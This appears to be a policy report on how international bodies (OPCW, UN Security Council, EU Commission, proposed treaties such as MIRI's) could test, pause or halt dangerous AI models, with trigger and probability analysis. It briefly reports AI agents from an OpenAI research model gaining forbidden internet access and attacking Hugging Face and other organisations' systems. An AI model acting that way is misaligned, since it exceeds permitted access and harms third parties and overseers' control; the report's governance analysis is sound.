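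The inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it within 12 hours of receiving the request. Stopping it requires a three-quarter majority of all members, or 31 votes, and neither the requesting state nor the suspected state may take part in the decision. If both are on the Council, opponents need 31 of the remaining 39 votes, and absences and abstentions have the same effect as votes for the inspection. The Council may block only requests it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention.

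The suspected state must give inspectors access within the requested site, but it may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It can offer the inspectors another way to establish the facts, such as a partial view of a sensitive room. Under the Convention's annex on verification, the state can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive to let them inside the perimeter, so the inspection is less of a surprise than the 12 hours' notice suggests.

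Afterwards, the Executive Council reviews the inspectors' report and decides whether the inspected state broke the Convention and whether the requesting state abused its right to ask for an inspection, in which case the requesting state may have to pay part of the cost. If a member breaks the Convention or keeps inspectors out, the Conference of all member states can suspend that member's rights, recommend joint measures against it or refer a grave case to the UN. The Conference suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 after OPCW investigators found that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons. But the OPCW cannot force its way into a site or close a factory.

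No state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018, after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma. They instead bombed three sites, at least one of them a questionable target according to the article. A state that requests an inspection may have to reveal how it got its information, and it will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. The accused state may also request an inspection in return. The threat of an inspection may still have deterred some violations, although that is hard to know.

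The voting rule would suit required tests better than halts. A test is a relatively small burden on a developer, so a body could reasonably let one go ahead unless a large majority objects. Letting one state's request start a halt on the same terms would be harder to defend. Judging by the record since 1997, member states may never request a test, so an AI body should probably let its own staff request one.

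### The UN Security Council

The UN Security Council has wider powers than any other international body. UN members gave it these powers in the UN Charter of 1945 and agreed, under Article 25, to carry out its decisions. Before using its strongest powers, which are in Chapter VII, the Council must find under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then order non-military measures under Article 41, such as trade bans and asset freezes, or authorise military action under Article 42.

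A binding measure needs nine of the Council's 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. An abstention does not count as a veto, so Resolution 825 passed even though China abstained. That resolution only called on North Korea to comply, and it was not an order because the Council did not act under Chapter VII.

The UN Security Council might be able to treat a dangerous AI model as a threat to the peace, because the UN Charter does not define the phrase and the Council has applied it to much more than war between states. In Resolution 1540 of 2004, the Council found that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons was a threat, and required every state to adopt laws to keep them from terrorists and other private groups. In 2014, it called the Ebola outbreak in Africa a threat to peace and security,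 although it did not impose binding measures. In its *Tadić* decision of 1995, the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that the Council's discretion is wide but must stay within the Charter's purposes and principles.

A model helping a terrorist group make a biological weapon would fit these precedents well. Agents that disabled power grids in several countries and that their developer could not stop probably would too. The Hugging Face attack would be a weak case, because two companies contained it and nobody suggested that it might lead to conflict between states. A model still in training is harder to judge. Resolution 1540 shows that the Council can act before an attack, but governments already agreed that the weapons it covered were dangerous, and they do not agree on whether frontier models are.

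If the Council made the finding, it could order the developer's home state to stop the training run and tell all other states not to sell chips to the developer. It could also put the developer on a sanctions list, as it has done with companies that helped weapons programmes. But governments would have to carry out each of these measures, because the Council has no officials who can enter a data centre. If a state refuses, the Council can impose further sanctions or authorise force.

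Most leading developers are in the United States or China, and either government could veto an order against its own companies. A veto can also weaken an order already in force. AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal* (2026) reports that UN sanctions still freeze Iran's foreign assets, but that in September Russia and China blocked a one-year extension for the experts who would monitor the sanctions. For most frontier models, then, the Security Council could legally find a threat to the peace, but passing a resolution would be harder.

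### The European Union's powers under the AI Act

The European Union's 27 members have given its executive, the European Commission, direct power over companies that sell AI models in Europe. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and include today's frontier models. National authorities enforce most of the Act, but the Commission has exclusive jurisdiction over these models (Orrick, 2024) and acts through its AI Office. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

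Its main powers are in four articles:

- Under Article 91, it may demand documents and other information from a developer.
- Under Article 92, it may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and may demand access to the model, including its source code.
- Under Article 93, it may require the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
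- Under Article 101, it may fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The official text, AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, lets the Commission "request" measures. Such a request works as an order, because a developer that ignores it can be fined under Article 101. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that refusing access for an evaluation can also lead to a fine.

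Article 93 sets a stricter condition for demanding that a developer reduce a risk than for restricting, withdrawing or recalling its model. The Commission can demand risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, which is roughly a risk of large-scale harm in the EU from the most capable models. Restriction, withdrawal or recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission would be unwise to rely on this difference, since EU law requires all its measures to be proportionate and the developer can challenge them in court. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

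The AI Office does the preparatory work, and the Commission takes formal decisions by a majority of its 27 members, one from each EU country. The EU treaties forbid these members to take instructions from any government, and no member state can veto an order.

The Act applies to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* includes the legal definition of making a model available, which is supplying it for distribution or use on that market as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The Commission can therefore order an American developer to withdraw a model from the EU market, but the developer could still sell it elsewhere. An order to fix a fault may have a wider effect, because the company may prefer to maintain one version for all its customers.

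Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission probably cannot order the withdrawal of the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. However, Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess risks that arise from development as well as use, so the Commission can ask how a company with models on the EU market tests new ones. This is much weaker than a power to stop a training run in Texas. The Act also excludes AI used only for military or national security purposes.

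### How the Commission has used its powers so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. Some requests concerned safety, security and outside testing. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, one of its vice-presidents, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

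On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told a journalist who asked about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission is also building secure facilities to test advanced models itself (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026). It will need them, because developers' tests alone would be weak evidence for a contested order.

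The Commission has tried to find out about problems sooner. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel for engineers and other insiders and a complaints channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. An anonymous report might have revealed the warning signs at OpenAI before the July attack. As of December 2026, there is no public record of an order to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, so nobody knows how quickly the Commission could issue one or whether a large developer would obey.

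### Why the European model is hard to copy

Of existing bodies, the European Commission comes closest to what an international AI authority would need to be. Several states created it, it can act without asking each of them, and its orders bind private companies without new national laws. The IAEA, the OPCW and the Security Council would have to ask a government to deal with the developer.

The Commission can do this because member states transferred powers to common institutions long before anyone proposed an AI law. In the 1951 treaty creating the European Coal and Steel Community, six states gave a common authority the right to issue binding decisions to coal and steel companies and fine them. The Commission later inherited those powers. In 1980, as demand for steel collapsed, it set compulsory production quotas for steelmakers and could fine any company that exceeded them. An international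 body has already ordered competing companies to produce less, which is close to what a halt on AI training would require. But the Commission was trying to protect the steel industry from falling prices, so steelmakers had more reason to welcome the limits than an AI developer might.

In the 1960s, the European Court of Justice held that people and companies could rely on European law in national courts, and that European law took priority over conflicting national law. Member states also agreed to pass many common rules by majority vote. When the EU adopted the AI Act, it could add AI to a system that already had courts, inspectors and a way to collect fines.

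States creating a new AI agency would have to agree all at once to let a foreign official command their companies, accept the judgments of a common court and change their own laws so that the official's orders took effect. EU members accepted these limits gradually and got a large common market in return. An AI agency would offer its members more safety and perhaps some access to technology. These benefits might be very valuable, but they are harder to show to voters than a common market.

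A group of states could copy part of the European arrangement. Each could pass the same law on access to its market and agree to act on the findings of a common testing body. A developer that wanted customers in those countries would have to cooperate, and no government would have to accept orders from the common body. But each government could decide not to act on the findings.

| | IAEA | OPCW | UN Security Council | European Commission |
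|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave the power | States, through the Statute, the NPT and safeguards agreements | States, through the Chemical Weapons Convention | UN members, through the Charter | EU members, through the EU treaties and the AI Act |
| Whom it binds | States with safeguards agreements | Member states, which regulate companies | All UN members | Developers with models on the EU market |
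| What it may order | Inspections and correction of a breach | Inspections, including at short notice | Sanctions, other binding measures or force | Information, evaluation, risk reduction, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| How it decides | Simple majority of Board members voting on most questions | A challenge inspection proceeds unless three-quarters of the Executive Council object within 12 hours | Nine of 15 votes and no veto | Majority of the Commission |
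| What happens on refusal | Finding of breach, referral to the Security Council, loss of assistance | Loss of membership rights, recommended joint measures, referral to the UN | Further sanctions or force, if the Council agrees | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

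## Proposed international bodies for AI

Apart from the European Commission, no international body can give orders directly to AI developers. Several groups of researchers have therefore designed new bodies that would ban dangerous training, pause it case by case, shut out products from poorly regulated countries, or do the most advanced work themselves. As of December 2026, no government has adopted any of these designs. In autumn 2026, governments agreed to much less, mostly to talk, share information and consider creating an institution.

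### An agreement that starts with the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in every field. Its researchers think catastrophe is the most likely result of building it with present methods. In November 2025, they published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI's *Summary* describes the treaty's 15 articles.

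The treaty would begin with the United States and China, because they lead the rest of the world in AI by a wide margin, and other countries could join later. An Executive Council, at first just those two states, would decide unanimously. It would appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, whose staff would track chips, verify how data centres use them, test models and update the rules. Either state could veto the technical body's decisions.

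The draft's limits depend on how much compute a developer uses to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Below 10^22 FLOP, a developer could train freely. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, it would have to report its code, data and planned compute, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run. The technical body could then ask for copies of the partly trained model and pause the run if it found something alarming. The draft bans all training above 10^24 FLOP. For post-training (further training after pretraining), the ban begins at 10^23 FLOP.

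These limits are very low. MIRI notes that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4. The ban would start at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of that amount and a hundredth of the threshold for Google's proposed American regulator. No developer could lawfully have trained GPT-4 or a 2026 frontier model under this treaty.

A related draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It uses the same limits but would be governed by an International Superintelligence Agency. The agency's council would have 15 member states, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which would hold permanent seats, and ten elected members. Most decisions would need only a majority, so no single state could block them. The agency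 could pause one training run or a whole class of runs, so it could stop several developers at once. The draft also presumes that anyone who trains beyond the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove intent.

### Can anyone verify the limits?

A developer can copy software in seconds and train a model in an ordinary-looking building. MIRI's researchers accept that software is harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, so they propose monitoring the hardware. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Their proposed treaty would put this supply chain under supervision. Countries would also have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. A facility that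 could not show what its chips were doing would have to close.

The size limit for clusters suits the training ban better than the reporting duty. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft puts the speed of one H100 at 990 trillion operations per second. At that speed, 16 of them would need to run continuously for about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But the same cluster could pass 10^22 in just over a week, and inspectors would probably never hear of it unless the owner told them.

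Hardware control works well for chips that have not yet been made, but less well for those already sold, because they have to be found first. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft gives states 120 days to locate, list and move them. To detect cheating, the MIRI agreement also relies on short-notice inspections, protected channels for whistleblowers, and the two governments' intelligence services, which would probably find a large hidden data centre sooner than a few hundred scattered chips.

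### Thresholds that go out of date

A fixed limit on compute becomes less useful as developers find more efficient training methods. If better methods each year halve the compute needed for a given level of ability, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take about 6 × 10^23 in four years, which is below the threshold of MIRI's proposed ban.

Researchers disagree about where to set the compute threshold. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found proposed thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousand-fold difference. Some researchers would count only the compute used for pretraining, while others would include later training or running the model. Most proposals provide for regular revision. One would have states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest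 revising it as often as every couple of months.

MIRI's researchers reply that the technical body could update the limits. In an emergency, its director-general could change them immediately for up to 30 days, after which the change would need the council's approval. The treaty would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, covering work on more powerful AI chips, ways to train a model across scattered computers, and new methods that greatly improve general-purpose models or reduce the compute they need. The technical body would monitor some of this research, and member states would prohibit the rest. MIRI cites as a precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treated certain nuclear knowledge as secret from the moment somebody produced it.

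The second reply solves the problem in theory but has serious drawbacks. A new training method would be harder for inspectors to detect than a stock of chips, because it may begin as a few lines of mathematics on a laptop. Each state would need an agency to decide which ideas its computer scientists may pursue and share. A government could also use such an agency to suppress research for other reasons.

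### What a ban would cost

A halt on more capable models might also stop research that could make them safe, since scientists often learn how a model misbehaves by studying one that does. The MIRI draft lets the technical body authorise training runs for narrow safety or medical purposes, and it does not restrict research that neither advances general capabilities nor undermines verification. Under the *If Anyone Builds It* draft, two-thirds of the council could exempt activities such as safety evaluations, even above 10^24 FLOP. These exemptions would protect much useful work, but not research that requires a more capable model, because the treaties are meant to prevent anyone from training one.

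MIRI's researchers concede that their agreement would give up some benefits of AI, end the American lead, impose costs on industry and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They say it could also lead to authoritarian rule in some ways, although they think the present race is more likely to. Two governments would control the inspectors, the thresholds and the exemptions, and could use them to keep everyone else behind. The 15-member council spreads this power more widely, but five of its seats are permanent.

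Enforcement would be hardest against the strongest members. Under the MIRI draft, a state has five days to answer an inquiry. If the council confirms a violation, it can require closer monitoring, make the state give up hardware, or call for sanctions. On a two-member council that decides unanimously, either government could presumably block a finding against itself. The draft therefore also authorises states to act on credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. They could restrict trade, freeze assets and, as a last resort, carry out narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. The council would review whether an attack was necessary and proportionate.

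MIRI's researchers argue that states already attack what they see as grave threats, so a treaty might at least limit how they do it. But the UN Charter generally permits force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. Two states could not make an attack on a third lawful by agreeing to it, and a state that had never joined the treaty would not have accepted the rule it was accused of breaking.

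### A pause that depends on audits

A compute threshold can instead trigger audits. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would let developers train models above the threshold only under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and have the authority to pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

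The three audits complement each other. A model test may show that the model can break into computers, but not whether a thief could steal its weights or whether staff would respond to an alarm. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff had seen forbidden internet access but failed to understand it. A governance audit would have been more likely to expose that weakness than another model test.

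A developer's compute use would trigger an audit, the network would judge the findings, and development would pause if the network found the risk unacceptable. Each state would have to make that decision binding in national law, probably by letting its own institute issue the order. This would change the institutes' role. Britain, for example, created its institute to test models and advise the government, without the power to stop a developer. The network would also have to decide what happens if the institute in a developer's home country disagrees with the others.

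In early 2025, Scholefield and colleagues listed the existing institutes as those of the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. China was not on the list, so a network of those institutes would have started without one of the two leading AI powers.

This design addresses the complaint about safety research better than MIRI's, because work continues unless somebody finds a reason to stop it. But it depends much more on the quality of the audits. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make evaluations valid, reliable and comprehensive. A small change in how testers word a question can change a model's score considerably, and the British institute has warned that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues reply that the treaty could start with measures that are ready now and adapt as research improves. That is reasonable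 for a treaty meant to last decades, but the first pause would still depend on the tests available at the time.

### Trading only with countries that meet the standard

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or models. It would check whether each country's laws and regulators met an agreed standard of oversight, which would avoid the need for a foreign official who can stop a training run. Member states would refuse to import goods whose production involved AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

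The model comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards for national regulators but does not ground aircraft itself. The US aviation authority checks whether other countries meet those standards, and airlines from a country that falls short cannot open new routes to the United States. Airlines therefore have a strong interest in their own country having a competent regulator.

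The organisation could not order a developer in an uncertified country to stop training a dangerous model, but other countries would close their markets to it. Any order to stop would come from the developer's own government.

This makes the plan easier to accept than a treaty with inspectors in every data centre. In one respect it also reaches further than the EU's AI Act, which applies to models on the European market, because Trager and colleagues' import ban would include products that a company made with a model it never released. That part of the ban would be hard to enforce, since customs officers cannot tell from a car or a medicine whether a particular model helped to design it. The ban on chip exports would be easier to apply and would probably hurt more.

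Trager and colleagues' proposal covers civilian AI but not military models. Its threat of trade restrictions would also be weak against the largest producers, since a small country that excluded American AI products might harm its own businesses more than it harmed American developers. Because trade pressure works slowly, certification would be of little use once a model had begun attacking other people's systems.

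### One laboratory for the most advanced work

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes replacing competing frontier developers with a single institution, the only one in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. MAGIC's member states would jointly support it, protect it with strict security and share the benefits, while private companies could continue to build narrow systems.

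Other plans for a joint laboratory specify a computing threshold above which it would take over AI development. Scholefield and colleagues describe a later version of MAGIC with a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, and Tolga Bilge's proposal for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory with a threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Bilge would also forbid the joint laboratory to exceed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

A joint laboratory would remove much of the reason to race, because no company could gain by reaching the frontier first. Safety researchers could study advanced models there, which a complete ban would prevent. If a model proved dangerous, the governing states could stop the work because they would already control the laboratory.

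But for MAGIC to be the only laboratory doing advanced work, states would have to shut down everyone else's. That would require a worldwide halt and the same kind of inspections as the MIRI draft. Hausenloy and colleagues do not address whether such a halt is politically feasible or what laws would enforce it. They offer MAGIC as a possible end point for governance.

MAGIC would also concentrate power more than any other design. Whoever controlled the laboratory would control the world's most capable AI, and no rival could reveal the laboratory's mistakes or offer a safer alternative. Hausenloy and colleagues answer that members would support the laboratory collectively and share its benefits fairly. Sharing the benefits would make membership more attractive, but it would not stop the managers or a few powerful states from misusing the laboratory, and states outside the consortium would have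 even less protection.

| Design | Members | Trigger | Power | Enforcement | Weakness its designers admit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | US and China first | Training above 10^22 FLOP, or restricted research | Approve, pause or ban training | Inspections, sanctions, force as a last resort | Lost benefits, exposed secrets, some risk of authoritarian misuse |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | States with AI safety institutes | Compute threshold, then an unacceptable audit result | Pause development | Network of institutes, through national law | Immature evaluations |
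| Jurisdictional certification | States that accept the standard | A country fails certification | Withhold certification | Import bans and chip export controls | Covers civilian AI only |
| MAGIC | States that support the laboratory | Any advanced AI work elsewhere | Exclusive right to develop | Worldwide halt by member states | No account of how to achieve the halt |

### The Call for Control of September 2026

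On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a statement that asks governments to consider a new institution. It carried 22 names at launch, from 20 states and the European Commission, and later more than 30. Stanciuc noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) that the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India were all missing at first.

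The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

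The Call creates no power to intervene and no duty to consult. It is not binding, sets up no agency and leaves the thresholds to later negotiation (Hindustan Times, 2026), and it does not openly ask for a slowdown (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). Even if states built the institution exactly as the Call describes, its strongest response to a dangerous model would be to call a meeting. Governments might agree on stronger action there, but each would still decide whether to take it.

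### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

Leaders and chief executives signed the Paris Declaration, or Paris Call, on 9 November, and the Dutch government published the text the next day. Government.nl lists nine states and nine companies as signatories, which differs from BetaKit's count. Britain, France and Japan signed, although none had joined the September Call at its launch.

Under the text that Government.nl published, developers promise to build mechanisms for switching off any model they control, even one still in training or used only by their own staff. This would cover an unreleased research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. But developers promise only to build the mechanisms. The text does not specify when they must use them, and gives nobody else the right to demand that they do. The words "within their control" also exclude copies of open-weights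 models that other people run.

The signatories also commit to following safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and to publishing the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a common format. These measures could help a future international body, which would need comparable results from different countries to apply one threshold to all of them.

The declaration gives nobody the power to intervene. It comes closer to a duty to consult than the Call does, because governments, researchers and developers commit to sharing information and giving early warnings. But they agree only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Their promise to share warnings is political, and a government or company could interpret it very loosely because the declaration does not define which incidents they must report, to whom or how quickly.

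### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China, the two states that MIRI's agreement would start with, held their first AI dialogue in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month, each government announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The next exchange was due by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

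A channel could be valuable in a crisis. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and Washington would need a quick and credible way to explain. But neither announcement defines "incident". The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks whether the term would include a stolen model or a market crash, and which people would answer on each side.

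Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes the result as an agreement on safeguards, but Trump told NBC only that both leaders thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails, and that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement from the talks that included this, so other governments have no text to hold the two countries to.

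The governments had confirmed a further dialogue for 27 November, as United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether it took place.

These arrangements amount to a limited political commitment to consult, since the governments agreed to hold another exchange and set up a channel. Neither announcement requires a government to use the channel after an incident, or to notify the other before a company trains a more capable model. The arrangements also don't give either country the power to intervene in the other's models.

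MIRI imagines a gradual path to its treaty that begins similarly. The two countries would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and would start tracking chips within their borders. Next they would open secure channels between senior officials and warn each other of major training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them only after that. The incident channel belongs to the second stage, but the governments have not announced the warnings about training runs that would make it useful for controlling development.

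Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times. MIRI's researchers reply that political will often seems absent until a crisis or near miss suddenly produces it. That has happened in other fields, but events in 2026 support their argument only modestly. After AI agents broke into other organisations' systems that summer, the United States and China agreed to talk about the risks, but neither accepted a limit on what its developers may train.

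## When an order is justified, and how it is reviewed and lifted

Governments may be more willing to let a body stop models if they know when it could do so and how a developer could get an order lifted. The rules have to cover each step of a case in sequence: the trigger (the finding or event that allows or requires the body to consider an order), the proof required, the choice of measure, the developer's hearing, the time limit, the appeal, the model's release from the order, and compensation for mistakes.

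### Three triggers and what each side must prove

The body could act when a model reaches a capability threshold, a measured level of ability at which extra duties or restrictions apply. It would have to prove that the model can, for instance, break into well-defended networks without human help, but not that the model is likely to do so. This test would let the body act before anyone is hurt, but also against a capable model that its developer guards well. The body would also miss a model whose testers failed to draw out its full ability.

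If the trigger is a serious incident, the body has to prove that the incident happened, that a particular developer's model caused it and that it could happen again. Real damage is better evidence than a test score, but an order that relies on it comes too late to protect the first victims. The developer also holds most of the records. After the attack on Hugging Face began, ten days passed before OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own.

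A body could instead require the developer to show that its safeguards are adequate, and act if the developer fails. This puts the burden of proof on the party that has the evidence. American drug makers have worked under a similar rule since 1938, when Congress required them to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. Nobody can prove a frontier model safe in every situation, so a hostile body could always ask for one more test. The 1938 law limited this risk by letting a company sell its drug if the government did not refuse the application within a set time, usually 60 days.

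These triggers would work best together. A developer would have to demonstrate its safeguards when a threshold was reached, and the body could order a short halt after an incident until it knew what had happened. Amodei's November outline for legislation combines thresholds and safeguards in roughly this way. According to Common Dreams, it would require companies to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and to meet mandatory safety thresholds before advancing it further.

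### Evidence from embedded evaluators

Governments may entrench bad rules if they regulate AI early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) calls this an evidence dilemma. It supports the approach of California's law, which has companies disclose evidence about their risks and public bodies check it.

Embedded evaluators could do some of that checking from inside a developer. They could measure a model's abilities during training, preserve the logs after an incident, and check whether the safeguards in the developer's safety plan are switched on. An evaluator who saw the early warning signs at OpenAI might have alerted an outside body weeks before the July attack, but might also have failed to understand them, as the company's staff did.

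Evaluators work at Anthropic because the company invited them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive proposed slowing down. The objection also applies to evaluators if the company chooses them, pays them or can end their access. A developer that can edit their reports could also withhold the most important finding from the body that needs it.

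Evaluators may also hope to work for the companies they assess. One writer of *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, and one adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves show how easily people move between the two sides in a small field, though they are not evidence of bias in the work. Daily contact can also make evaluators deferential, even without a job offer. In 2009, David Beim of Columbia University reported to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks they oversaw.

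The body should therefore choose and pay the evaluators itself, and the law should guarantee their access and let them report directly to the body. It could also limit how long they stay with one developer, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does by normally moving its resident inspectors at power plants after seven years at most. Banning evaluators from joining the developer for a year or two afterwards would also help, although it would deter some of the few people who can do the job. Evaluators should give evidence but not decide on the order, because people who have spent months building a case are poorly placed to judge it.

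### How likely must the harm be?

Suppose a halt would cost a developer and its customers $2 billion and would prevent a harm of $100 billion. The halt is worthwhile if the chance of that harm is above 2%, because the expected harm is then more than $2 billion. At 3%, for example, the expected harm is $3 billion, but at 1% it is $1 billion and the halt costs more than it saves.

All the figures in this example are invented. Before testing, the body believes that 5% of models of this kind are dangerous, a figure called the prior. The test detects 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 40 of the 50 dangerous ones and 95 of the 950 safe ones. A flagged model therefore has a 40 in 135 chance of being dangerous, or about 30%. For any prior *p*, the chance after a flag is 0.8*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)).

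A 30% chance that the model is dangerous easily justifies the halt, which costs $2 billion and prevents an expected harm of about $30 billion. Yet 95 of the 135 halts, about seven in ten, would stop a safe model.

| Prior | Chance of danger after a flag | Chance of danger after a pass | Flagged models that are safe | What the 2% rule implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.02% | 99% | No halt, even after a flag |
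| 1% | 7.5% | 0.2% | 93% | Halt only after a flag |
| 5% | 30% | 1.2% | 70% | Halt only after a flag |
| 10% | 47% | 2.4% | 53% | Halt, even after a pass |
| 20% | 67% | 5.3% | 33% | Halt, even after a pass |

The test affects the decision only if the prior lies between about 0.25% and 8.4%. Below that range, even a flagged model is unlikely enough to be dangerous that an order isn't justified, and above it, even a model that passes is still too likely to be dangerous. With a prior of 5%, the probability of danger already exceeds the 2% threshold before anyone runs the test. The calculation would then justify holding back every such model until it passes, which is an argument for making developers show that their models are safe.

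Many civil courts ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. If the body had to prove danger to that standard, it could not order the halt in this example, even though the halt would prevent about 15 times as much expected harm as it would cause. It would make more sense to apply that standard to the facts, such as whether the testers ran the test properly, and to weigh the danger itself as a risk.

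Quick review matters because so many halts would be mistaken. If the $2 billion builds up evenly over 60 days, clearing a safe model on day 15 saves $1.5 billion. But repeating the same test would not be enough, because a pass would only reduce the chance that the model is dangerous from 30% to about 9%, even if the repeat's errors were independent of the first result. To reduce it to 2%, reviewers would need a test that detects about 96% of dangerous models without raising more false alarms.

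The calculation also assumes that a halt always prevents the harm. If a halt works only half the time, the chance of harm has to exceed 4% to justify one. The prior is harder to settle, because frontier models have so far caused too few disasters for anyone to estimate it from experience. A body that chose the prior after seeing the test result could justify almost any decision, so somebody has to set both the prior and the acceptable level of risk beforehand.

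### The British "power to stop"

The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants elected ministers to decide how much risk is acceptable. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in British safeguards. One, headed "Power to stop", is the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models only because developers cooperate. If the institute judged a model dangerous and the company disagreed, nothing would guarantee that anyone acted. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had also found that British regulators could neither test AI systems before release nor prevent the release of one that posed an unacceptable risk, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

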